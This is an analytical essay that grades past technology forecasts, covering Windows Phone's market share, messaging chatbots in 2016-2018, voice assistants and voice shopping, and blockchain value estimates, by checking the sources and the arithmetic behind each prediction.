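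In its June 2011 update, IDC made the forecast conditional, "assuming that Nokia's transition to Windows Phone goes smoothly" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011*, 2011). IDC expected Windows Phone to have only 3.8% of the market at the end of 2011, so its share would have to grow more than fivefold in four years, and nearly all of that growth depended on the transition. IDC assumed the transition would go smoothly, but a client deciding whether to write apps for Windows Phone needed to know how likely that was.

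Several people raised the problem at the time. The journalist Larry Dignan, quoted in Redmond Magazine's *Smartphone Market To Grow* (2011), said Nokia would have few Windows phones to sell until 2012 and was "essentially taking a year off." Customers who left in the meantime might not return. Weintraub accepted IDC's 2011 figures but had "no idea" where the 2015 ones came from, since the market leader hadn't existed three years earlier.

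Weintraub's complaint applies to most long-range forecasts of this market. In September 2010, the research firm Informa expected Symbian to have 32% of all smartphone users in 2015, according to Fortune's *Analyst* (2010). Nokia abandoned Symbian about five months later. Campbell (2015) recalls in *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* that Gartner predicted in 2009 that Symbian would lead the market in 2012, and that IDC repeated its Windows Phone forecast in 2012 but moved the date to 2016. Campbell ran a rival research firm and was advertising its record, so he had a reason to pick the worst examples. Still, IDC's revision shows how a forecaster can postpone a failing prediction instead of dropping it.

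IDC and Gartner were both reacting to the same announcement and apparently made the same assumption about Nokia's customers. Their forecasts were therefore not independent, and their agreement should have added very little to anyone's confidence.

### Gartner's mobile-first forecast

In December 2014, Gartner (2014) predicted that by 2018 more than half of users would "go to a tablet or smartphone first for all online activities." Its analysts had noticed that people in poorer countries often had a smartphone and no other device. They expected people in richer countries to use a phone while out, a tablet for longer sessions, and a PC for complicated work.

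The forecast got the direction right and gave a size and a date, but it is unclear what would count as success. Someone who reads the news, chats and shops on a phone but files a tax return on a laptop fits the forecast if "first for all online activities" means the device they usually pick up, but not if it means every single activity. Gartner's own expectation that people would keep PCs for complicated work suggests that many users would fail the stricter test. Testing either reading would take a survey of which device people turn to first, because device sales and page views don't measure that. The grade is unscorable, though the forecast was probably a hit on the looser reading.

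Even a fully correct forecast from Gartner would have been less impressive than it sounds, because predicting the last part of a shift that is well under way is much easier than spotting one in advance. By the end of 2014, seven years after the iPhone's launch, annual smartphone sales had already passed a billion units.

### Why people moved to smartphones

Smartphones' largest advantage was that people already carried phones. Gallup found that half of US adults had one by early 2000. People replaced their phones every few years, so smartphone makers could offer a better version of something they were going to buy anyway, rather than persuade them to carry another device.

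Phone companies then subsidised handsets to win subscribers and earned the money back through monthly bills. RCR Wireless News' *Marketing mired in miscues* describes how this unintentionally led customers to switch companies for a cheap new handset, so companies had to subsidise upgrades for existing customers too. The subsidies were expensive, but they spread new hardware quickly, and each upgrade gave customers a chance to change platforms. They also undid Ballmer's argument, since most later buyers paid less up front than the price he objected to.

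Mobile phones and smartphones were useful to their first buyers immediately, without friends or shops having to join. The earliest mobile phones could call any ordinary telephone, and the first iPhone could open existing websites and play music its owner already had. By contrast, Chris's travel agent in White's Telescript example was useless until an airline installed the right software.

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, a year after the first iPhone, so apps can't explain the phone's early sales. The store let small developers reach and charge every iPhone owner without a separate deal with each phone company, which helps explain why developers moved to the iPhone. Each new app also made the phone more useful to the next buyer.

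These explanations come from looking back at a success, when reasons for it are easy to find. Windows Phone is a useful check because it had most of the same advantages. Its buyers also already carried phones, could get subsidised handsets, and could call anyone and browse the web from the first day. It lacked a good supply of apps. The first three advantages help explain why people moved to smartphones, but a forecaster in 2011 could not have used them to predict which smartphones people would buy.

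## Chatbots on messaging apps, 2016 to 2018

By early 2016, some investors and company heads thought people had grown tired of apps. They expected people to order flowers, book flights and follow the news by messaging chatbots, or "bots", which are programs that answer requests inside a messaging app such as Facebook Messenger. The idea had largely failed within two years, but hundreds of millions of people later used ChatGPT through a chat window, which makes the forecast unusually hard to judge.

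### The claims of early 2016

In January 2016, Chris Messina, the product designer who proposed the hashtag, published *2016 will be the year of conversational commerce* (Messina, 2016). According to Social Media HQ's summary, he predicted that people would start talking to companies through Messenger or WhatsApp that year and would find it completely normal.

The same month, the investor Sam Lessin made a larger claim in Slow Ventures' *On Bots, Conversational Apps and Fin* (2016). He bet that the shift to bots would be "far more disruptive and interesting" than the move from the web to mobile apps, but added in the same sentence that it might matter less than the earlier move from boxed software to the web. Lessin was also building Fin, an assistant that combined software with human staff, so he had money and work at stake.

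Microsoft and Facebook followed in the spring. According to Nadella and Myerson's transcript, Satya Nadella used the March 30 speech that likened bots to new applications to call the idea "Conversation as a Platform," and said Microsoft was "in the very early days of this." On April 12, Facebook opened Messenger to bots from outside developers. Marcus (2016), in *Messenger Platform at F8*, said more than 900 million people used Messenger each month and promised bots for weather, traffic, receipts and shipping notices. According to Harvard's *Facebook Bets Big on Bots with Messenger Platform*, Mark Zuckerberg said people would "never have to call 1-800-FLOWERS again."

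### Why the forecast seemed reasonable

Lessin argued that people no longer wanted to install new apps, so developers had to spend more and more to find customers. Forrester's *Bots* (2016) reported that people spent 84% of their app time in five apps. A bot needed no installation, and its code ran on the developer's servers, so the developer could fix a mistake for everyone at once. Facebook pointed out that a single bot would work on iPhones, Android phones and the web.

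Messaging apps gave chatbots a large existing audience. More than 1.4 billion people used one by the end of 2015, about 75% of smartphone owners, according to Nieman Reports' *The Medium is The (Text) Message*, and the four largest had more monthly users than the four largest social networks. Smartphones had spread partly because people already carried phones, and bots seemed to have the same advantage. But people used messaging apps to talk to friends and family, so the apps' popularity didn't show that people wanted to talk to businesses such as florists.

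WeChat was the main precedent. In China people could already shop and send payments without leaving it, and Lessin saw American companies preparing to copy the Asian messaging services. Ted Livingston, chief executive of the messaging app Kik, looked at WeChat more closely that summer and found "no major conversation-based service" in it. People discovered services through friends or QR codes and used them immediately, without installing anything. If Livingston was right, WeChat showed that a messaging app could become a platform, but gave almost no support to the idea that people would want to converse with the businesses on it.

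### Many bots, little data on use

Stan Chudnovsky, Facebook Messenger's product chief, wanted "thousands and thousands" of bots in the first year (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Facebook Messenger’s Product Chief Talks About His Love Of Chat Bots*). By July 2016 there were already about 11,000, and some 23,000 developers had signed up for Facebook's bot-building tools. The number of bots reached 30,000 in September, 100,000 in spring 2017 and 300,000 in 2018.

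The number of people who used the bots is much less clear. PYMNTS's *Facebook Messenger’s 11,000 Bot Expansion* noted that Facebook gave no number of users when it announced the 11,000. In 2018 Chudnovsky defended the project by citing 8 billion messages between businesses and customers. VentureBeat's *Facebook Messenger passes 300,000 bots* reported this as a daily total, up from 2 billion a year earlier, but Facebook had given the 2 billion as a monthly figure, so the 8 billion may be monthly too. Messenger and WhatsApp together carried about 60 billion messages a day in 2016. Eight billion a day would be 13% of that total, while 8 billion a month would be less than half of 1%. The 8 billion figure also doesn't separate messages sent by bots from those sent by human staff.

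In a December 2016 survey of about 500 Americans aged 18 to 34, 58% said they had used a chatbot, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate*. Retale, a company that makes shopping software, commissioned the survey. That is a large share for a new product, but the question covered every kind of chatbot and counted people who had tried one only once. Slow Ventures' *Bots in 2016* (2016), Lessin's six-month check-in on his own forecast, reports that developers had told him a tiny minority used their bots heavily and most of the others never came back.

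### What the "70% failure rate" measured

The most famous statistic about these bots, a 70% failure rate, comes from a February 2017 article in The Information, a technology news site. The article reported that third-party bots on Messenger and M, Facebook's own assistant, had difficulty meeting requests without human help. Facebook had been testing M with about 2,000 people since August 2015, and human staff took over when the software couldn't handle a request. Naked Security's *Facebook or Google* (2017) quotes the finding second-hand, saying that in tests the technology "could fulfil only about 30%" of requests without human agents. The 70% figure counts the remaining requests as failures.

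Other publications changed the claim when they repeated it. Netimperative reported that 70% of chatbot interactions failed. Lee, in *Chatbots were the next big thing in 2016*, applied the figure to the bots themselves and wrote that 70% of the more than 100,000 on Messenger were failing to meet simple requests. Digiday's *Drop it like it’s bot* attributed the number to Facebook. Dice's *Bots* reversed the meaning by using "with" instead of "without", stating that the bots fulfilled 30% of requests "with human agents".

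Lee's version, that 70% of bots fail, is the most misleading. It suggests that the other 30% may work well and that a customer only has to find one of them, but if 70% of requests need a person, even the best bot may be unreliable.

The 70% figure probably describes M, or mostly M. Facebook could count the requests that M's software passed to a person, whereas many businesses' bots had no person to pass requests to. Netimperative's account also treats outside bots separately and says only that they "had issues". If so, the failures were in automating the work rather than in serving users, because M's staff still got them their cinema tickets and, in one reported case, piñatas. None of these accounts gives the number or difficulty of the requests in the tests, so the 70% can't serve as a general failure rate for chatbots.

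### How the bots worked, and why long exchanges broke

The simplest bots looked for keywords and sent a canned reply. More ambitious developers used Wit.ai, Facebook's engine for interpreting ordinary language, which they trained with sample conversations. A typical bot of this kind would handle a restaurant booking in three stages:

1. *Classify the request.* The bot compares the message with its examples and picks one purpose, or "intent", from a fixed list, such as booking a table or cancelling one. This was already difficult. Facebook advertised that its DeepText system could tell "I need a ride" from "I just came out of the taxi."
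2. *Fill in the details.* A booking needs a number of people, a day and a time. From "a table for four on Friday" the bot extracts the number and the day, and finds that the time is missing.
3. *Follow the script.* The bot asks for the time, checks whether a table is free and confirms the booking.

Suppose the customer answers, "Eight, or earlier if we can sit outside." The script was written to accept a time, but this reply also contains a condition and a new request. The developer had to anticipate such replies and write a branch for each one. Even with only three possible replies at each of five steps, a conversation can take 243 paths. Lee also complained that bots quickly lost the context of a conversation, so they could fail to interpret a customer's reference to something said earlier.

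Errors compound over a conversation. If a bot handles each turn correctly with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the exchange, it completes *n* turns with probability *p*ⁿ. A bot that gets 85% of turns right will finish a five-turn exchange about 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

| Success per turn | Success over five turns | Success over ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
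| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

These rates are illustrative, since Facebook published none, but they show how a bot could impress an audience with a single answer and still be useless for booking a table. If each request took five turns, an error in about one of every five turns would be enough to lower the overall success rate to 30%, like the one in Facebook's tests.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that people never repeat themselves. If the bot always noticed a mistake and had one more try with the same 85% chance of success, it would get through 98% of turns and 89% of five-turn exchanges. But a bot that misreads a message with high confidence won't ask the user to repeat it.

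Lessin gave a similar explanation at the end of the year, in Slow Ventures' *Bot Check-In* (2016). He called the available language tools "90% solutions at best", good enough for a demonstration but not for a dependable service, and guessed that each additional nine of accuracy would take ten times the data and effort. Facebook's experience with M fits his guess. According to a person who spoke to The Information, Facebook's researchers first thought M would need tens of thousands of requests to learn to book a restaurant on its own, and later raised the estimate to many millions.

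Facebook tried to fix this by having people type less. In March 2017 it gave bots permanent menus and let developers turn off free text, as The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) reported. Buttons largely solve the problem of multiplying errors, because a tap leaves little to misunderstand. However, a bot made of menus is a small app in a chat window that has to compete with full-sized apps. In April Facebook released a version of M that only offered simple suggestions, such as calling a taxi when friends discussed going somewhere. Opus Research's *The New M* (2017) observed that tasks like hailing a ride vary little and are fairly easy to automate. The original M closed on January 19, 2018, according to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018).

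### Doubts at the time

Several people warned of these problems at the time. Just before Facebook launched bots on Messenger, Forrester analysts Julie Ask and Michael Facemire wrote that the technology wasn't sophisticated enough and that apps such as Uber already gave people what they wanted with "nearly zero friction." They expected bots to be "a tool or an enabler," not the next big thing. On launch day, Ben Schachter of Macquarie Research doubted that users would adopt the bots and wanted to see results before getting excited (SiliconANGLE, 2016).

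The journalist Erin Griffith tried Poncho, a weather bot, which could not identify her location even after she sent it a map pin. The day after the launch, Griffith (2016) predicted "a swift backlash" in *Boom With A View*, after which bots would quietly improve, much as early phone apps had.

Fred Wilson's doubts are more telling because he had invested in Kik, which ran its own bot platform. Four months after the launches, he wrote in AVC's *Checking In On Chat Bots* that he would be "hard pressed to name a super popular chat bot" on any of the main messaging services, although developers had built over 20,000 for Kik alone. He reported Livingston's conclusion that users did not want conversational interfaces, but thought that new habits take time and that bots might still need one breakthrough app.

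Lessin came to blame distribution as well as technology. Unlike Apple's App Store, Messenger gave small developers few ways to get noticed, and he called it "too locked down". An app could appear on the home screen, while a bot sat in a list of conversations beside messages from friends. Developers also did not know how they would get paid. Lessin admitted that most bots were just "crappier versions" of existing apps. He thought poor distribution and poor quality made each other worse, since platforms had little reason to promote bad bots.

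David Marcus, the head of Messenger, conceded in December 2016 that bots were not yet good enough to replace apps. A few months later the clothing retailer Everlane, one of Messenger's first partners, dropped its bot and went back to email.

### Grading the forecasts after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 it had 900 million weekly users, about as many as Messenger had each month when Facebook opened it to bots. ChatGPT's language model writes each reply based on the conversation so far, instead of following a script or choosing from a developer's list of intents. It can therefore usually handle a condition or a change of mind that nobody planned for.

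| Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Messina: talking to companies by chat becomes normal in 2016 | Many young adults had tried a chatbot, but "normal" has no threshold | Unscorable |
| Lessin, January 2016: the 2016 shift to bots is more disruptive than the move to mobile apps | No such shift by the end of 2017 | Miss |
| Nadella: conversation can have as much impact as the web or touch | No date | Unscorable |
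| Chudnovsky: thousands of Messenger bots within a year | About 100,000 | Hit, but only on supply |
| Forrester: bots will not be the next big thing in 2016 | They were not | Hit |
| Griffith: a swift backlash | Investors and retailers lost interest within a year | Hit |
| Lessin, December 2016: no mass shift to bots in 2017 | None happened | Hit |

Social Media HQ judged Messina's prediction more favorably and was amazed at "how closely Messina nailed it." That verdict is defensible because his definition of conversational commerce included chatting with a company's human staff, but it is based on an impression of what people found normal.

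The best argument that the enthusiasts were vindicated is that people did turn out to want to talk to software, which many sceptics had denied. Syd Lawrence, whose company built menu-driven bots, told The Register in 2017 that "no one wants to talk to a chatbot." Livingston drew much the same conclusion from Kik. Both had watched people reject bots that couldn't understand them, and inferred that people didn't want to converse with software at all. In December 2016, Lessin still expected people to talk to bots in the long run, but thought good ones might be years away without a sudden leap in the technology. ChatGPT arrived six years later, after roughly such a leap.

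One argument against counting ChatGPT as a success for these forecasts is that it came too late. Messina's forecast allowed one year, and doubling that gives him until the end of 2017. Lessin compared the shift with "the last decade's move" to mobile, so a generous reader might allow him ten years, which would include ChatGPT's release. But he also predicted that developers would move their services out of apps and into bots. ChatGPT became popular as a single product that answers questions and writes text. OpenAI's later plugins and app store may bring other companies' services into it, but its popularity alone doesn't show that this has happened.

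The forecasters were also wrong about which company would own the platform. In mid-2016 Lessin named Facebook, Google, Apple and Amazon as the main rivals, but ChatGPT came from OpenAI, which in 2016 was a new research laboratory with no messaging app. Microsoft did better than most by investing in OpenAI from 2019. A developer who had spent 2016 writing scripts for Messenger gained very little when people finally started using chatbots widely, because neither the scripts nor the customers carried over.

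Lessin's original forecast therefore remains a miss, though he was right about the direction, since people did come to like typing requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT's user numbers don't show whether the separate forecast, that a chat window can also replace apps as the place where other companies reach their customers, is right.

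## Voice assistants and screenless browsing

In 2014 Amazon began selling the Echo, a speaker that answers spoken requests through an assistant called Alexa. A decade later there were more than 500 million Alexa devices, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*. Forecasters had expected people to speak half of their searches, browse the web without a screen and spend tens of billions of dollars a year by voice. There is little sign that any of this happened on time, although nobody published the figures needed to check most of the forecasts.

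Part of the difficulty is that many of the forecasts and statistics mix two kinds of "voice search". The search-software company SISTRIX separates spoken queries that bring up an ordinary page of results from those that get a spoken answer. Only the second kind could move people off the screen, because the first replaces typing but the user still reads the results.

### How "speech or images" became "voice"

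In September 2014 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told a deep learning meetup that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images." VentureBeat (2014) reported that people already made one in ten Baidu queries by voice. The magazine Fast Company, which interviewed Ng that month, made the forecast conditional on progress continuing "at its current rate," as quoted in Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019).

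Ng had good reason to expect growth in China, where many people were coming online for the first time on a phone and had never learned to search by typing. But the current rate wouldn't have been enough to reach 50%. Baidu's voice search was about two years old, so it had gained roughly five percentage points a year. Five more years at that pace would have brought it to 35%. Growth would have had to speed up, or image searches, which were much rarer than spoken ones in 2014, would have had to supply the other 15 points.

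The investor Mary Meeker included the forecast in her widely read 2016 slide deck on internet trends. As summarised in Quartz's *Mary Meeker’s 2016 internet trends report*, her version still credited Ng and mentioned images. Marketers then dropped both details. Bizibl's *Just say it*, an advice article for marketers, credits the audience-measurement firm comScore with predicting that half of all searches will be voice searches by 2020. The polling company YouGov also attributed the number to "a report by ComScore."

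| Version | Claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ng at the meetup, 2014 | Half of queries by speech or images in five years | |
| Ng in Fast Company, 2014 | At least half of all searches, if progress continues | "At least" and a condition added |
| Meeker, 2016 | At least half of all online searches by voice or image by 2020 | Condition lost, deadline slightly later |
| Marketers | Half of all searches by voice by 2020 | Images, Ng and Baidu lost, comScore added |

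In January 2020, the year the prediction was supposed to come true, the search consultant Brodie Clark emailed comScore about it. The company replied that it had not published the prediction and pointed him to Ng. When Clark asked what it had done about the error, comScore said it explained whenever anyone asked.

Dropping image searches from the forecast made it harder to fulfil, and dropping the mention of Baidu extended it to countries where most people had grown up with keyboards. Wrongly crediting it to comScore probably did the most to spread it, because comScore's business is measuring what people do online. The credit made a hopeful remark by an executive whose company was investing in speech recognition look like a research finding.

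### What share of searches people spoke

Search companies know how many queries their users speak, but they have published very little about it. Google's best-known figure, from 2016, is that people spoke 20% of searches "in the Google App on Android," as its marketing site, Think with Google, put it. Adviso and SISTRIX were both trying to correct the 50% myth, but Adviso misreported this figure as 20% of mobile searches and SISTRIX as 20% of all US searches. Both of these broader categories include queries typed into an iPhone's browser, which Google's figure doesn't cover. SISTRIX adds that Google's total included commands such as "set the alarm", which are not searches in the ordinary sense.

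Search Engine Journal broadened Microsoft's figure in the same way. Its headline, *Bing Says 25% of All Searches are Voice Searches*, applies the figure to every search on Bing, but the article's first sentence limits it to searches from the Windows 10 taskbar.

Surveys are less misleading, but they count people rather than searches. SISTRIX collected 26,720 answers in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2017 and 7,620 in November 2019, and concluded that voice search use had not grown significantly. Adviso cites a 2018 survey of 2,000 American mobile users, in which 23% used voice for a search or a command at least once a day and 40% never did. If the daily users spoke every query and everyone else typed, well under half of searches would be spoken, unless the daily users searched far more than other people.

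The consultancy Oliver Wyman estimated that about one in eight Google searches in 2018 were made by voice, but did not show where the number came from. All the available evidence suggests the share was far below 50%, but no search company published the actual figure, so neither Ng's forecast nor the slogan can be scored.

### Gartner's two forecasts of late 2016

Gartner predicted that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen by 2020, but its forecast did not define a session. It reasoned that voice would let people use the web while driving, cooking, walking or exercising, so the share of waking hours without instant access would "approach zero."

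This is a reason to expect more browsing overall, but not less browsing on screens. If people browsed on screens as much as before, they would have had to add three screenless sessions for every seven on a screen to reach 30%. SISTRIX looked for the evidence behind the forecast and found that Gartner's analysts had cited a 2014 Google survey. That survey described the habits of people who already used voice search and reported no share of users or sessions.

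A trade article, *No Screen?*, noted that mobile browsing took eight years from the launch of the iPhone to reach 30% of web traffic, while Gartner expected voice to get there in about five. The article called this "tremendous growth," but the shorter timeline could equally have been a reason to doubt the forecast. A speaker had to turn a page with menus, pictures and links into a few sentences, which most pages weren't written for, while a phone only had to show the same page smaller.

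Nobody seems to have counted screenless sessions. At the Japanese launch of a new version of Alexa, an Amazon manager said customers in Japan had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years, or about 27 million times a day (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). On a broad definition of a session, Gartner may have come closer than its critics think. Its prediction is unscorable, though it probably missed on any definition that a web publisher would accept.

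In December Gartner (2016) also predicted that 20% of all smartphone interactions would go through virtual personal assistants such as Siri by 2019. This time it published a baseline from a survey of 3,021 people in the US, the UK and China. 42% of the American respondents and 32% of the British had used an assistant on their phones in the previous three months.

The baseline doesn't measure the share of phone interactions that the forecast predicts, since asking Siri one question in three months was enough to count as a user. If 40% of owners used an assistant and everyone used their phone equally often, those owners would have to use an assistant for half of everything they do on their phones to bring the overall share to 20%. The survey figures also conflict with each other. Gartner reported that 54% of British and American respondents had used Siri in those three months, which is more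 than had used any assistant. Presumably that percentage covers only people who use assistants, but Gartner's announcement doesn't include an explanation.

"Interaction" is as vague as "session" and could mean unlocking the phone, opening an app or each tap on the screen. Gartner also wrote that voice was "not the only UI" for assistants and gave shopping by text in WeChat as an example, so a generous scorer could count much ordinary messaging in China. This forecast can't be scored definitively either, but it was probably a miss. Its grace period ended in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release.

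### Forty billion dollars by voice

The consultancy OC&C predicted in February 2018 that voice shopping would be "the next disruptive force in retail." Its British announcement, OC&C Strategy Consultants' *Voice shopping in the UK to be worth £3.5bn by 2022* (2018), expected sales to grow from £0.2 billion. For the United States, the trade report *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* (2018) gave OC&C's figures as $1.8 billion in 2017 and $40 billion by the end of 2022. (Fox Business' *Voice shopping sales to reach $40B by 2022* applied the $40 billion to both countries together.)

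OC&C expected the share of American homes with a smart speaker to rise from 13% to 55%. That alone would multiply voice sales by about four, but OC&C forecast 22-fold growth. It reported that 36% of speaker owners already shopped by voice, spending $300 a year each. Even if every owner in 2022 had shopped by voice and spent that amount, sales would have been only about $21 billion, so reaching the forecast would also have required average spending to almost double.

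In August 2018, The Information reported that only 2% of Alexa speakers had been used for a purchase that year, and that 90% of people who tried it did not try again. Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* adds that Amazon disputed the numbers but offered no others. Consumer surveys gave much higher figures. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent* cites one in which more than 70% of speaker owners had bought something through their device within three months, and found it "very difficult" to reconcile the surveys with Amazon's internal data.

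The later evidence supports the low figure, at least for money spent. An Amazon spokeswoman told the Journal in 2024 that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but would not say how much they bought or how often. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said shopping through Alexa brought in no meaningful revenue. America's largest online retailer owned Alexa, which was the leading assistant on smart speakers. If its voice sales were too small to matter, a $40 billion market is very hard to believe, so the forecast is a miss even without an official total.

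### Why people used voice for so little

Speech is a fast way to enter text. A study Ng co-wrote, discussed in Language Log's *Voice recognition for English and Mandarin typing revisited*, found it three times faster than typing on a phone. But listening to search results takes longer than scanning them on a screen. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, ten results of twenty words each take 80 seconds to read aloud. With a screen, a person can glance down the list, skip most of it and go back to the third item without having to remember it.

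Voice assistants tended to read out a single answer. This works when someone asks for the capital of Panama, but not when they are choosing a hotel or a pair of shoes. Adviso also doubted that anyone would explore a bank's or travel agent's website after hearing a reply of about 200 characters, so those businesses had little reason to care about voice.

Amazon tried to make Alexa a platform. Outside developers could build "skills", the equivalent of apps, but a speaker has no home screen to display them, so users usually had to know that a skill existed and remember its name. Sam Lessin found a similar problem with Messenger bots, but voice made it worse because a chat window can at least display a menu. Developers also had trouble earning money. One developer, Jo Jaquinta, said in 2018, "I know no app that pays for its development costs itself," as quoted by WARC.

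People kept using voice for short requests with short answers, often when their hands were busy. In the 2018 survey that Adviso cites, the car was the most common place to use voice, and people mostly asked for directions, jokes, music and the weather. Reuters Institute's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News* studied speaker owners in the US, the UK and Germany and found mostly basic use, with "much consumer frustration around more complex tasks." The basic uses were popular and lasting, but they didn't replace much of what people did on a screen.

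Some observers were cautious at the time. Forrester's *Voice Search Will Eventually Revolutionize Search Marketing* called voice search "incredibly over-hyped," although its title still predicted a revolution without giving a date.

### Alexa's losses and the move to Alexa+

Amazon sold Echo speakers at or below cost and planned to earn the money back when people used them. Its managers justified this internally with "downstream impact", an estimate of what customers spend elsewhere at Amazon after buying a device. The estimate made sense for the Kindle, whose owners buy ebooks, but not for the Echo, which people mostly used to set alarms and check the weather. Teams could also count the same money twice. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV Stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's membership programme, both device teams could claim part of the subscription.

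"We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer," a former senior Amazon employee said. According to internal documents the Journal obtained, Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That total covers every Amazon device, including Kindles and Ring doorbells, which made a profit. Fortune (2024) attributed a $5 billion loss in 2022 to "the Alexa division", but Fortune (2022) had attributed annual losses of that size to the whole devices unit. Alexa's own losses aren't public, though they were clearly large.

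Amazon responded with Alexa+, a new version built on generative AI. In 2024, some of the engineers working on it doubted that people would pay for it, and most users don't have to. By October 2026, Prime members got it at no extra charge on Echo devices, tablets, a phone app and the web (Hively, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, 2026). In Japan, where it launched that month, everyone else pays 3,000 yen a month after a free trial (ケータイ Watch, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*, 2026). Bundling the assistant with Prime spreads it quickly, but it also makes the number of users a poor measure of whether they value it enough to pay.

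Amazon (2026) puts the number of people using its new Alexa products in the "hundreds of millions". It says they speak to the assistant two to three times as much as before and give it harder tasks. A language model removes some of the old obstacles. At the Japanese launch, a presenter asked for raincoat suggestions, had Alexa put the second one in her shopping cart, and asked it to book a table for four. But the uses Amazon listed for its existing Japanese customers were still alarms, weather, music, video and family calls.

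The new Alexa is also less of a voice product than the old one. Three of the five devices Amazon announced in October 2026 have a display, the largest 16 inches across. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used Amazon's shopping assistant in the past year, but that figure doesn't separate speaking from typing. ChatGPT also lets people speak or type in the same conversation. Speech seems to be succeeding as one more way to use an assistant that also has a screen, which is fairly close to Ng's description and far from Gartner's.

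### Grades, and a bet designed to be judged

| Forecast | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ng: half of queries by speech or images within five years | No later share from Baidu | Unscorable |
| Marketers: half of all searches by voice by 2020 | 20% in one Google app in 2016, little growth in surveys to 2019 | Unscorable, almost certainly a miss |
| Gartner: 30% of browsing sessions without a screen by 2020 | No definition and no count | Unscorable, probably a miss |
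| Gartner: 20% of smartphone interactions through assistants by 2019 | No definition and no count | Unscorable, probably a miss |
| OC&C: $40 billion of US voice shopping by 2022 | No meaningful revenue at Amazon, according to former staff | Miss |
| Adviso, 2019: voice will be far from half of searches in 2020 | Same as for the marketers' slogan | Unscorable, almost certainly a hit |

Four of these forecasts included a percentage and a date, but nobody can score them. The forecaster also needs to name who will measure the result and how.

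In 2019 the researchers Chris Welty and Lora Aroyo made a bet on whether voice would become the standard interface to intelligent assistants. The bet appeared in *The AI Bookie*, a column in *AI Magazine* for predictions "whose accuracy can be clearly and unambiguously judged". In a 2021 follow-up, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker recalled that each of the column's bets took several months to write. The two sides had to agree on exactly what they disagreed about, and this often changed their positions.

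The follow-up announced no winner for the voice bet, and no ruling seems to have appeared since. It did suggest settling bets in general by counting the papers at major AI conferences that support each side. Such a count is public and hard to manipulate, but it measures what researchers think, so it could give the wrong answer to a question about what people use. In the 2000s, for example, the thousands of papers on software agents would have been misleading. A better test would be to sample requests to several named assistants on an agreed date and count how many were spoken and how many were typed, if the companies would release the data.

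Few people wanted to bet. By 2021 the column had published only three full bets, and no one had challenged any of ten predictions by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. The organisers suspected that researchers disliked an even chance of being publicly wrong. Marketers who repeated the 50% slogan avoided that risk because they could attribute the figure to comScore.

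## Blockchain platforms

Blockchain enthusiasts expected the technology to change how companies and governments keep records and whom they trust to keep them, whereas smartphones, chatbots and voice assistants each gave people a new way to reach services. Between 2015 and 2019, enthusiasts forecast that blockchains would hold a tenth of world GDP and add trillions of dollars in business value. The best-known record-keeping projects have closed, but cryptocurrencies and digital dollars have grown enormously.

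### What a shared ledger does

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold identical copies of. When someone proposes a new entry, such as a payment, the computers check it against the existing record and use a shared procedure, called a consensus mechanism, to agree on the next batch of entries. Each batch includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a copy with an altered entry no longer matches the others. Two banks that trade normally keep separate databases and rely on a clearing house to work out who owes what. If they shared a record that neither could secretly alter, they would have nothing to reconcile and less need for an intermediary. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) accordingly predicted that blockchains would replace the institutions people rely on for trust in finance, contracts and voting. It also described smart contracts, programs on the ledger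 that pay out automatically once certain conditions are met.

Anyone can join bitcoin's ledger, but companies mostly preferred "permissioned" ledgers, which admit only approved members and let them hide some of their data from one another.

### Gartner's trillions

In October 2017 a Gartner analyst expected the "business value" of blockchain to reach $176 billion by 2025 and more than $3.1 trillion by 2030, according to Unlock Blockchain (2017). Gartner (2019) repeated both figures in June 2019. Less than five months later, Gartner (2019) kept the $3.1 trillion figure but said half of it would arrive by 2025, in an announcement promoting a book by two of its analysts.

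Half of $3.1 trillion is about $1.55 trillion, nearly nine times the June figure for the same year. To reach $3.1 trillion, business value would have to grow by more than 75% a year from 2025 to 2030 if it started at $176 billion, but by only 15% a year if it started at $1.55 trillion. In its October announcement, Gartner gave no reason for the change.

Nobody can check either figure for 2025, because Gartner's announcements don't define business value. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner predicted in its 2017 list that cryptocurrencies would supply more than half of that value through 2023. Blockchain easily passed both figures if the market value of cryptocurrencies counts, but it may have missed even the lower one if only savings and new revenue at ordinary companies count.

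Gartner was also cautious in the June announcement. It predicted that 90% of companies' existing blockchain platforms would need replacing by 2021, and its analyst Adrian Lee said that many chief information officers overestimated the technology. Gartner (2022) found that from 2016 to 2021, an average of 45% of chief information officers said their organisation had no interest in blockchain. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast of $1.55 trillion of value by 2025, unless most of the value was going to come from other sources.

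### A tenth of world GDP

In the Forum's 2015 survey of technology executives and experts, 58% of respondents expected 10% of world GDP to be "stored on blockchain technology" by 2025. As a baseline, the Forum put the value of all bitcoin at about $20 billion, or 0.025% of a world GDP of $80 trillion. Ten per cent would be $8 trillion, so the respondents were expecting 400-fold growth in ten years, or about 82% a year. (The baseline itself looks too high. Bitcoin traded at around $250 in the spring of 2015 and about 14 million coins existed, which comes to $3.5 billion.)

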